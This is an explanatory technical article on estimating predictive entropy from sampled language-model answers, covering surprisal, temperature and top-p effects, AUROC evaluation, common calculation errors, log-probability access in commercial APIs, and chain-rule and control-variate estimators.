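# Predictive entropy for free-form language model answers: estimating uncertainty from sampled responses

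## Language models as probability distributions over answers

Large language models answer questions in free text that is about as fluent when the answer is wrong as when it is right. Even strong models are wrong fairly often. In the September 2026 results of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. If each answer came with a score that was higher when the answer was more likely to be wrong, a person could check the doubtful answers or the system could decline to give them.

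Predictive entropy, one candidate for that number, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the different answers it could give to one question. The hope is that a model without the relevant fact will give different answers on different tries. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a model, asked for the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Newer models still vary in this way, even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models answer easy questions correctly every time, in which the best score was 92.4%.

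### Tokens and the probability of a whole answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. More precisely, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. English tokens are mostly whole words, but a 12-word German title in the same textbook takes up 27 tokens.

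To write text, a program picks one token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Answering works the same way: the question is the text so far and the answer is its continuation. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of an answer y, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

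This is the ordinary product rule of probability, and it is exact. Each factor takes into account everything that came before it.

Every answer ends with a special token that means "stop here". As an invented example, suppose a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, "Darwin" 0.95 after "Charles", and the end token 0.9 after that. The answer "Charles Darwin" then has probability 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684. If "Darwin" has probability 0.15 as the first token, again with 0.9 for stopping, the one-word answer "Darwin" has probability 0.135. The end token makes "Charles" and "Charles Darwin" separate answers, even though one begins with the other. If generation always stops eventually, the probabilities of all finished answers add up to 1, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers even though no one has listed them.

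### Surprisal and entropy

The product of many probabilities is often tiny. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each give about 0.00003. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, surprisal is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.61 nats.

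The sequence surprisal of an answer is the sum of its token surprisals, which equals −ln p(y | x). For "Charles Darwin" above, the sum is 0.22 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 0.38 nats, and for plain "Darwin" it is 2.00 nats. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) calls token surprisal "token-wise entropy" and sequence surprisal "sequence-wise entropy". These names can mislead, because entropy is a property of a whole distribution rather than a single outcome.

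Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its own probability. Predictive entropy applies this to whole answers:

H(Y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x), summed over all possible answers y

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model names the capital of France as Paris with probability 0.5, Rome with 0.4 and London with 0.1. The terms −p ln p are 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230, so the entropy is 0.94 nats. It would be 0 if the model gave Paris a probability of 1, and ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the maximum for three answers, if all three were equally likely. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the likely answers, here about 2.6. The formula uses only the probabilities, so swapping those of Paris and Rome would not change the entropy.

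The entropy sum is easy to compute for a classifier. An image classifier with 1,000 labels outputs all 1,000 probabilities at once, so the sum has 1,000 terms. For free text, the sum has a term for every possible string of any length. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^T strings of length T, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 strings of length ten alone. Malinin and Gales (2020) pointed out in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* that an exact calculation would require running the model on every string.

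Classifier labels are also mutually exclusive, whereas different strings can mean the same thing. The sum above counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as separate answers. Semantic entropy, a later variant, groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy.

It takes little computation to draw a random answer from the model's distribution and calculate that answer's exact probability. The standard estimate of predictive entropy is the average surprisal of K answers drawn this way.

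### Sampling, greedy decoding and temperature

Sampling an answer means choosing each token at random, in proportion to its probability, until the end token is chosen or the text reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at every step. In principle it produces the same answer every time, so it can't be used to measure how widely the probability is spread over answers. It also doesn't always find the most probable answer. Suppose "The" has probability 0.6 as the first token and leads to ten equally likely sentences, while "Paris" has probability 0.4 and is always followed by the end token. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a sentence with probability 0.06, even though the answer "Paris" has probability 0.4.

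Temperature is a setting that reshapes the distribution before a token is sampled. The network produces a raw score u for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program divides every score by the temperature τ before applying softmax, so a token's probability is proportional to e^(u/τ). A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. As τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

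Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for", with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The last column gives the entropy of each row.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
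| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.38 |

The network is the same in every row, but the entropy differs by a factor of seven, so a predictive entropy value means little without the temperature. It also means little without the top-k and top-p settings, which are commonly used because plain sampling occasionally picks a bizarre, improbable token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches p. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with k = 50 and p = 0.9.

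Experiments often sample answers at two temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues took one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, marked it right or wrong, and used ten more answers at temperature 1 to measure the spread. The experiment therefore pairs an entropy score for the question with a correctness mark for one answer.

### Scoring an uncertainty measure

The usual test of an uncertainty measure is whether it ranks wrong answers above right ones. The standard summary is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. (Kuhn and colleagues print this definition with right and wrong swapped, which would make a perfect measure score 0. It is evidently a slip, as they also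 say that higher is better.)

Suppose a model answers five questions. It gets two wrong, with entropies of 2.1 and 0.6, and three right, with entropies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every entropy would not change it. For the same reason, it does not establish the entropy above which a user should distrust an answer.

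One reason for choosing AUROC is that entropy is not a probability of being wrong, and such a probability is hard to calculate for free text. Kuhn and colleagues considered the Brier score, which compares predicted probabilities with outcomes, but rejected it because it would require the total probability of all possible phrasings of the correct answer.

Testing an uncertainty estimate requires deciding which answers are right, which is trivial for multiple choice but a weak point across the literature for free text. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and 2026. About 60% used AUROC. To mark answers, 38.8% of the papers used another language model as judge, 28.3% used word overlap with a reference answer, and only 9% used human marking. Of the 61 papers with automated marking, only 14 checked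 it against human judgments.

A common overlap score is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference exceeded 0.3. Rules like this work tolerably for very short answers, but with longer ones they can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. If the reference is "Paris", the usual version of the measure gives "It is Paris" 0.5 and "It is not Paris" 0.4, so both pass, while a correct ten-word sentence that ends in "Paris" scores 0.18 and fails.

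Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem. They kept an overlap rule for short phrases, but for full sentences they asked GPT-4 whether the given answer meant the same as the reference, after finding that GPT-4 gave the best results against human marking. A model judge handles paraphrase better than an overlap rule, but it also makes mistakes, and its verdict can vary from run to run. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi and colleagues, 2025) found that ROUGE and a related overlap score, BLEU, disagree substantially with each other and with model judges.

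In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli and colleagues (2025) argue that marking errors unrelated to the uncertainty score only add noise to the AUROC, while errors correlated with the score favour some methods over others. Answer length can produce correlated errors because it affects both certain uncertainty scores and certain marking rules. In their human evaluation of 450 answers, model judges came closest to human judgement.

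Marking errors can greatly distort how uncertainty measures rank. Ilia and Aziz compared seven measures on 100 trivia questions answered by a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Predictive entropy ranked last under human marking, but its average rank was 1.3 under the poorest automated markers. Small differences in AUROC between methods therefore seem suspect unless someone has checked the marking.

### Where the measure comes from

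In the late 1940s and early 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied how well people could guess a text letter by letter. Next-token prediction is a version of the same task, with tokens in place of letters. The use of entropy to flag errors in generated text is much more recent and began outside question answering. Malinin and Gales worked on machine translation and speech recognition, where researchers had usually caught errors by training a second, supervised model to spot wrong words. They wanted a method that didn't need labelled errors. They used ensembles, which pool the predictions of several trained models, partly because disagreement between the models helps separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the task. They set out the entropy of whole sequences and ways to approximate it from a limited number of outputs.

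Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, applied predictive entropy to large language models to compare it with other methods. They hypothesized that invented answers are diverse, so they sampled 200 answers per question from a single model at temperature 1 and averaged the surprisals. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, entropy tended to be lower when the model was right. On programming problems, entropy became less informative as models grew, because larger models found many different correct programs. They concluded that entropy was not a robust sign of whether a model knows an answer.

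Kuhn and colleagues then made free-form question answering the standard test. They used a single unmodified model instead of an ensemble, cut the number of samples to about ten, and introduced semantic entropy, which they compared with baselines that included predictive entropy. Much of the later work follows that pattern, including the paper by Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature* and the medical study by Wang and colleagues. Predictive entropy has stayed in use longer than many of the methods meant to improve on it, and its use has spread beyond text. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to models that take audio as input, and *LProp* (2026), which studies language model agents, computes it from ten sampled runs.

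## Computing the estimate from K sampled answers

The number of sampled answers, K, was 200 for Kadavath and colleagues and 5 for Wang and colleagues. The computation has the same five steps for either value.

1. Fix the prompt x. Everything the model reads before it answers belongs to x, including instructions and example questions, because a change to any of it changes the distribution.
2. Draw K answers at temperature 1, starting each one afresh from x.
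3. For every token produced, including the end token, record the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.
4. Add up the logarithms within each answer and flip the sign. The result is the answer's sequence surprisal.
5. Average the K surprisals.

If y_{i,t} is the t-th token of the i-th answer, the estimate is

Ĥ = (1/K) Σᵢ [ −Σₜ ln p(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,1}, …, y_{i,t−1}) ]

Asking the model to list ten answers in one reply cannot replace step 2, because each answer after the first would be conditioned on the earlier ones and so would come from a different distribution.

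To illustrate steps 3 and 4, suppose an answer has three tokens, the last being the end token, with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Their surprisals are 0.693, 0.105 and 0.223 nats, which add up to 1.02. Multiplying the probabilities first gives 0.36, and −ln 0.36 is also 1.02. For long answers, only the sum is safe, because the product can become too small to store. For example, the product of 150 token probabilities of 0.5 rounds to zero in single-precision arithmetic, which makes its negative logarithm infinite.

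### Why the average estimates the entropy

Sampling supplies the weights in the entropy formula, since an answer with probability 0.4 turns up in about 40% of draws. The first line below is for one random answer Y, and the second is for the average of K of them:

E[−ln p(Y | x)] = Σ p(y | x) × (−ln p(y | x)) = H(Y | x)

E[Ĥ] = (1/K) × (H + H + … + H) = H(Y | x)

The estimate is unbiased for any K, even K = 1. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times, the results would average out to the true entropy. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) also defines predictive entropy as an expected surprisal that a sample average approximates. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses the same definition but averages over prompts as well, to get one number for a model rather than one for each question.

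The second line of the proof doesn't require the answers to be independent, so the estimate is still correct on average when draws are correlated, only noisier. In the extreme case, a program that reuses one random seed gets K copies of the same answer, and its estimate is no better than one from a single draw.

The proof requires sampling each answer with the probability the model gives it. Kuhn and colleagues state this requirement, but one of the two sampling methods they used, multinomial beam sampling, doesn't meet it because it keeps several partial answers at once and favours the more probable ones.

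### A worked example

Take again the model that names the capital of France as Paris with probability 0.5, Rome with 0.4 and London with 0.1. The three answers have surprisals of 0.693, 0.916 and 2.303 nats, and the true entropy is 0.943. Suppose five draws give Paris, Rome, Paris, Rome, Paris. The estimate is

(3 × 0.693 + 2 × 0.916) / 5 = 0.782

If the last draw is London instead, it is

(2 × 0.693 + 2 × 0.916 + 2.303) / 5 = 1.104

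One rare answer moves the estimate from below the true value to above it. With five draws, there is a 59% chance that London never appears, and then the estimate is at most 0.916, the value for five Romes. If London appears at least once, the estimate is at least 1.015. The estimate is therefore too low in 59% of cases and too high in the other 41%. Unbiasedness means only that these errors average to zero over repeated samples. The typical size of the error in a single estimate depends on K.

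The calculation estimates how much the model's answers vary without comparing the sampled answers with one another. If the model gives Paris a probability of 0.5, five samples that are all Paris still give an estimate of 0.693 nats. The surprisal of Paris reflects the 0.5 probability left for other answers, even if none of them is sampled.

### Mistakes that change the number

Most of the mistakes below produce a plausible number, so they are easy to miss. The table shows two of them on the same draws. The last column gives the value each calculation approaches as the number of draws grows.

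| Calculation | Paris, Rome, Paris, Rome, Paris | Paris, Rome, Paris, Rome, London | Unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 0.782 | 1.104 | 0.943 |
| Each distinct answer counted once | 0.805 | 1.304 | 1.304 |
| Surprisal multiplied by probability again | 0.355 | 0.331 | 0.343 |

The estimate must count a repeated answer each time it occurs, because repetition is what gives probable answers their larger weight. If duplicates are removed, an improbable answer counts as much as a probable one, and more sampling doesn't help. Kuhn and colleagues call their formula for semantic entropy unbiased, but taken literally it has this problem, because it averages over the distinct meanings in the sample and counts each one once. In their example, two wordings of "Paris" have a combined probability of 0.9 and "London" has 0.1. Once both meanings have been sampled, the formula gives 1.20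 nats, whereas the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats.

The estimate averages −ln p over the sampled answers. The definition of entropy uses −p ln p because it sums over all possible answers, but sampling already weights each answer by p, so including the factor p in the average applies the weight twice. In the table, this error gives the set with the rare answer a lower score than the set without it. The quantity −p ln p peaks at a probability of about 0.37 and shrinks towards zero below that. Nearly every free-text answer is far less probable than 0.37, so the error can reverse the ranking. An answer with a surprisal of 30 nats would contribute about 0.000000000003 instead of 30.

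**Leaving out the end token.** Some programs strip the end token before scoring. For "Charles Darwin", the invented answer from the previous section, this lowers the surprisal from 0.38 to 0.27 nats. The lower figure is the surprisal of any answer that begins with "Charles Darwin", rather than of "Charles Darwin" as the complete answer.

**Token limits.** When generation stops at a token limit, the recorded probability is that of a prefix, which is the combined probability of all the answers that start that way. This is at least as large as the probability of any one of them, so the surprisal comes out too low. If the program applies the limit to every answer, the average estimates the entropy of the answer up to that limit, which is at most the entropy of the full answer.

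Wang and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens, which a detailed medical answer can easily exceed. The missing text may well affect the estimate. When Cao and colleagues had models without instruction tuning continue encyclopedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens, entropy per token rose as the text went on. It is better to raise the limit and report how many answers still reach it than to discard the unfinished answers, which biases the sample toward shorter ones.

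**Sampling from a trimmed distribution.** Top-k and top-p sampling remove improbable tokens, so the answers no longer come from the model's own distribution. Suppose Paris, Rome and London are single tokens and p is 0.9. Paris has probability 0.5 and Rome 0.4, which together reach 0.9, so top-p sampling removes London and draws Paris with probability 5/9 and Rome with probability 4/9.

The result then depends on which probabilities the program records. With the rescaled probabilities, the average tends to 0.687 nats, the entropy of the trimmed distribution. With the model's original probabilities, it tends to 0.792 nats, which is a cross-entropy because the answers come from the trimmed distribution and the surprisals from the original one. Neither value equals the original distribution's entropy, 0.943 nats. Inference software can report either kind of probability, so it is worth checking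 which. Sampling at a temperature other than 1 causes the same mismatch.

An estimate from trimmed sampling may still be useful for ranking questions. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, trimmed in both ways. But the estimate is a biased measure of the model's entropy, and it isn't comparable with one from untrimmed sampling.

The three-capitals test runs the program on a few thousand simulated draws with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the result should be close to 0.943. A program that passes is probably free of the first two errors. The other errors arise when the program generates text or reads its probabilities, so checking for them requires real output. The things to check are whether the list of log-probabilities ends with the end token, how many answers hit the limit, and which sampling settings were used.

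### Cost

Generating the K answers takes most of the computation. The arithmetic is trivial, and the model already computes the token probabilities when it writes an answer. The K answers are usually generated in addition to the one the user sees, so Farquhar and colleagues needed eleven answers per question, and Wang and colleagues needed six.

Sampling takes little computation when the answer is one line long. For a 500-token answer, ten samples add 5,000 tokens. Generating them in parallel can shorten the wait, but the computation is still roughly ten times that of a single answer. Aichberger and colleagues consider this impractical at scale and propose scoring a single greedy answer instead.

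Predictive entropy takes less compute than semantic entropy on the same answers, because it doesn't need a second model to decide which answers mean the same thing.

### Access to token probabilities

The estimate requires the log-probability of each generated token, but not the model's weights or the probabilities of other tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get these log-probabilities and has full control of the sampling settings. For models behind a company's API, access depends on the company, and in 2026 OpenAI and Google both restrict it.

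According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a developer can ask the API to return, along with the text, each token's log-probability and a list of the most likely alternatives. The estimate needs only the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The reference lists no separate field for the end token, so a user has to check whether the returned list of tokens includes it.

Some models don't support the settings needed to compute this estimate. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability, temperature and top-p settings unless they have set "reasoning effort" (how much the model reasons before answering) to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so predictive entropy can't be computed for either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but the estimate then describes the model with reasoning off, and its answers may be distributed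 quite differently with reasoning on.

Google has reduced access to log-probabilities. In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and suggested using them to build more reliable applications. About a year later, they were missing from the newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug. The reply was that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The thread doesn't cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026.

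J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. But since September 18, 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, so a new project can't rely on them. A developer's post on the same forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer Interactions API lacks the log-probability fields that its older interface has.

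Users are also losing control over sampling. In July 2026, Google deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings in the Gemini API. On Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google Cloud ignores any values users set for these parameters. Even if these models returned log-probabilities again, a user couldn't ensure that the answers came from the untrimmed distribution at temperature 1.

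Ready-made code exists for open-weight models. *LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit of many uncertainty measures for language models. One component, documented in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.monte_carlo_normalized_sequence_entropy*, uses the log-probabilities of sampled answers, and its "samples_n" parameter sets K. It works only with what the toolkit calls white-box models, which the user loads directly instead of querying over an API. The component computes length-normalised predictive entropy, which divides each answer's surprisal by its number of tokens. This is not the estimate defined above, and the two can rank questions differently.

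Without log-probabilities, a user can sample K answers and count how often each occurs. For example, the answers Paris, Rome, Paris, Rome, Paris have frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, which give an entropy of 0.673 nats. This plug-in estimate treats the sample frequencies as the true probabilities. It works tolerably when answers are short and often repeat word for word. However, it cannot exceed ln K, which is 2.30 nats for ten answers, and it reaches that maximum whenever all K answers are worded differently. With answers of a full sentence or more, that can happen on nearly every question, whether or not the model can answer it correctly.

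## How token-level and sequence-level entropy relate

The standard estimate uses only the probability of each sampled token. However, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, and using all of these probabilities gives a second way to estimate the same entropy.

### What papers mean by "token entropy"

In the toy vocabulary used earlier to illustrate temperature, the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The token surprisal is 0.82 nats if the program draws "all" and 2.53 nats if it draws "that". The next-token entropy at this position is 1.21 nats whichever token the program draws, because it is the average of all four surprisals, weighted by their probabilities.

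In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also call a surprisal an "entropy", as Wang and colleagues do. They use "token entropy" for the surprisal of the token produced. They define "Predictive Entropy" as the sequence surprisal of a single answer, but add that in practice the term usually means the average over several answers. The usage has some basis, because the surprisal of one randomly drawn token is an unbiased, if very noisy, estimate of the next-token entropy. But a reader who wants to reproduce a result has to check the formula, because the name is ambiguous. A formula with a sum over the vocabulary gives a next-token entropy, while one with only the probability of the token produced gives a surprisal.

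A surprisal requires only one log-probability per token, but an exact next-token entropy requires the whole distribution, so users cannot compute it if their API returns only the most likely alternatives. Summing −p ln p over a partial list gives a value that is too low, because every missing term is positive. In the example, the sum is 0.73 nats instead of 1.21 if the list contains only "all" and "the".

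### The entropy chain rule

Predictive entropy is the average of summed token surprisals, and the chain rule comes from doing that averaging in two stages.

First, fix a position t and the text so far. The program draws the next token from the next-token distribution, so the average surprisal at that position, given that text, is by definition the next-token entropy. Write it as

h(x, y_{<t}) = −Σ p(v | x, y_{<t}) ln p(v | x, y_{<t}), summed over all tokens v, including the end token

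where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. Second, average over the texts that could have come before. Doing this at every position and adding up the results gives

H(Y | x) = E[ Σₜ −ln p(Yₜ | x, Y_{<t}) ] = E[ Σₜ h(x, Y_{<t}) ]

The entropy of whole answers equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies along a randomly sampled answer, including the entropy at the step that produces the end token.

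*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) describes text generation as a tree, which makes the chain rule easier to picture. The root is the empty text, each node is a partial text, and each edge has the probability of the token it adds. Once the end token has appeared, it repeats with probability 1. These extra steps have zero entropy, so the tree can handle answers of different lengths. Every node has a next-token entropy, and the chain rule multiplies each of these by the probability of reaching that node and adds up the products.

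Suppose a model asked to name an American city answers "Boston", "New York" or "New Orleans", each with probability 1/3, and that each word is one token. The first token is "Boston" with probability 1/3 or "New" with probability 2/3, which gives an entropy of 0.637 nats. After "Boston" the answer always ends, so the entropy there is 0. After "New", the tokens "York" and "Orleans" are equally likely, so the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. After that the answer always ends. The chain rule gives

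0.637 + (1/3) × 0 + (2/3) × 0.693 = 1.099

which is ln 3, the entropy of three equally likely answers.

The rule requires each entropy to be conditional on the text so far. Pooling the sampled answers and computing the entropy at each position separately can count the same uncertainty twice. In the example, the second position holds "York", "Orleans" or the end token, each a third of the time, so its pooled entropy is 1.099 and the total is 1.735. This total is too high because the second position's entropy still includes the uncertainty about "Boston" versus "New", which the first token has already settled.

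### Two estimates from the same sampled answers

The sequence-level estimate is the one from the previous section, the average summed surprisal of K sampled answers. The chain-rule estimate replaces each token's surprisal with the next-token entropy at that position:

Ĥ_chain = (1/K) Σᵢ Σₜ h(x, y_{i,<t})

Malinin and Gales present both the chain-rule and sequence-level estimates, in a version that pools several models and divides each answer's total by its length. Without that division, both estimates are unbiased for any number of samples K and converge on the predictive entropy as K grows. The next-token entropies must be computed from the distribution used for sampling, at the same temperature.

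Malinin and Gales state that their length-divided versions also agree in the limit, but this holds only when all answers have the same length. In the city example, "Boston" has two tokens and the other answers have three, counting end tokens. The length-divided surprisals average 0.427 nats and the length-divided entropies average 0.402 nats, and sampling more answers doesn't close this gap. The two-stage argument fails because the answer's final length isn't yet fixed when the next token is drawn.

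The chain-rule estimate needs no extra runs of the model, but it does need a sum over the vocabulary at every step, perhaps 100,000 terms, where the sequence-level estimate looks up a single number. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) analyses the running time of a very similar sum. The model's last layer already performs many multiplications for each vocabulary item to produce the probabilities, so the extra sum doesn't change the order of the running time. An implementation must either compute the sum during generation or store every distribution.

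### Why one answer is not enough

The next-token entropies along a sampled answer add up to the sequence entropy only on average. If the program samples "Boston", the sum is 0.637 nats. If it samples "New York" or "New Orleans", the sum is 0.637 + 0.693 = 1.330 nats. Neither sum equals the sequence entropy, 1.099 nats, because a single answer follows only one branch of the tree. An answer that begins with "Boston" never reaches the node after "New", so the uncertainty there adds nothing to its sum.

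One answer is enough to calculate sequence-level entropy only if the next-token entropies add up to the same total along every path, for instance if all answers have the same length and the entropy at each position doesn't depend on the earlier tokens. This is rarely true of language, where a single word can narrow the possible continuations to one.

The sum for a randomly sampled answer is right on average, but greedy decoding always starts with "New" here, so its sum is 1.330 on every run and averaging over runs doesn't correct it. The summed next-token entropies of a greedy answer may still be a useful uncertainty score, but they are not an estimate of predictive entropy.

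### Neither estimate is always steadier

Malinin and Gales expected the chain-rule estimate to be more stable with few samples, because it uses the whole distribution at each step instead of one token's probability. This is often true. Suppose every answer consists of two independent tokens, and that at each position one token has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. The next-token entropy is 0.325 nats at both positions whichever tokens are sampled, so the chain-rule estimate is always 0.650 nats, which is exactly the entropy. The sequence surprisal ranges from 0.21 to 4.61 nats, depending on the answer sampled. In the city example, however, the chain-rule estimate is the less stable of the two.

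| Sampled answer | Probability | Sequence surprisal | Summed next-token entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens: both likely | 0.81 | 0.211 | 0.650 |
| Independent tokens: one unlikely | 0.18 | 2.408 | 0.650 |
| Independent tokens: both unlikely | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.650 |
| City: "Boston" | 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.637 |
| City: "New York" or "New Orleans" | 0.67 | 1.099 | 1.330 |

With independent tokens, the sequence surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.93 nats, so an average over ten answers has a standard error of 0.29 nats, nearly half the entropy, while the chain-rule estimate has no error. In the cities example, the sequence-level estimate is exact with one sampled answer, while the chain-rule value has a standard deviation of 0.33 nats.

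The difference between the two quantities explains both results. For one sampled answer, let S be the sequence surprisal, C the sum of next-token entropies, and D = S − C. D is positive when the program happened to draw less probable tokens than average, and negative when it drew more probable ones. Its expected value is zero. Since S = C + D,

Var(S) = Var(C) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(C, D)

If D is uncorrelated with C, it only adds noise, and the chain-rule estimate is steadier. The sequence-level estimate is steadier when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh Var(D), which means that probable tokens tend to lead to uncertain continuations and improbable tokens to nearly certain ones. In the city example, "New" is the more probable first token but leaves a second choice to make, while "Boston" completes the answer. These two effects cancel exactly, so the total surprisal is the same for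 "New York" (0.405 + 0.693) and "Boston" (1.099 + 0).

### A variance guarantee that failed

The chain-rule estimate resembles a standard statistical technique, Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity by its average given some of the information. If δ is an unbiased estimate and T is the information kept, then

Var(E[δ | T]) ≤ Var(δ)

so the replacement never raises the variance. The chain-rule estimate applies this to each token. It replaces the surprisal of the next token by the average surprisal given the text so far.

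Amini and colleagues used the idea to estimate KL divergence, which measures how far one model's distribution is from another's. Developers use KL divergence when they train a model on human feedback, to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. It is the average, over answers drawn from the first model, of the logarithm of the first model's probability divided by the second's. This has the same form as entropy, with a log-ratio in place of −ln p. Their estimator replaces each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point.

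Their paper includes a theorem that this estimator never has a higher variance than the plain average. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, to write positive film reviews, and measured its divergence from the original on 512 prompts with 4,000 samples each. The estimator gave the same mean as the plain average and cut the standard deviation by about a third.

*Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) disproves the theorem with a counterexample. Suppose the first model produces only the strings "ax" and "bx", each with probability 1/2. The second gives each of these probability 1/4 and gives "bz" the remaining 1/2. The first model's probability for "ax" or "bx" is twice the second's, so every sample from the first model gives ln 2, or 0.693, and the plain average has no variance. The token-by-token replacement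 gives 0.144 for "ax" and 1.242 for "bx". The mean is still 0.693, but the variance rises to 0.302.

The inequality above holds for each token separately but fails for the sum, because the variance of a sum also depends on how its terms vary together. The city example shows this for entropy. Replacing the first token's surprisal, which is 1.099 or 0.405, with the constant 0.637 removes all of that term's variance. The second token's surprisal, 0 or 0.693, already equals the next-token entropy, so it doesn't change. But the variation in the first term used to cancel the variation in the second, so removing it makes the sum vary.

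A full Rao-Blackwellisation would average over everything still to come, not just the next token. Re and colleagues describe this ideal by assigning each partial text a number, which they call a potential. If the potential is the expected final surprisal given the text so far, the estimate has zero variance. Nobody can normally compute this potential, because its value for the empty text is the entropy the user wants to estimate. The chain-rule estimate corresponds to a cruder potential, the surprisal accumulated so far, with nothing added for the rest of the answer.

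### Combining the two estimates

Re and colleagues propose a remedy that uses both calculations. Because D has an expected value of zero, subtracting any fixed multiple of it from S leaves the expected value unchanged:

E[S − cD] = H(Y | x)

A quantity with a known mean that is used in this way to reduce noise is a control variate. Setting c = 0 gives the sequence-level estimate, and c = 1 gives the chain-rule estimate. The variance is lowest at

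c* = Cov(S, D) / Var(D)

With the best coefficient, c*, the combination is never noisier than either estimate alone. In the worked examples, c* is 1 for the independent tokens and 0 for the cities example, so the combination equals the exact estimate in both.

In practice, c* is unknown and the user has to estimate it from samples. Using the same answers to choose c and to compute the estimate can bias the result. Re and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting. They choose the coefficient on one part of the sample, apply it to another, and rotate the parts. Five or ten answers to a question are very little data for choosing a coefficient, so cross-fitting looks more useful for large samples.

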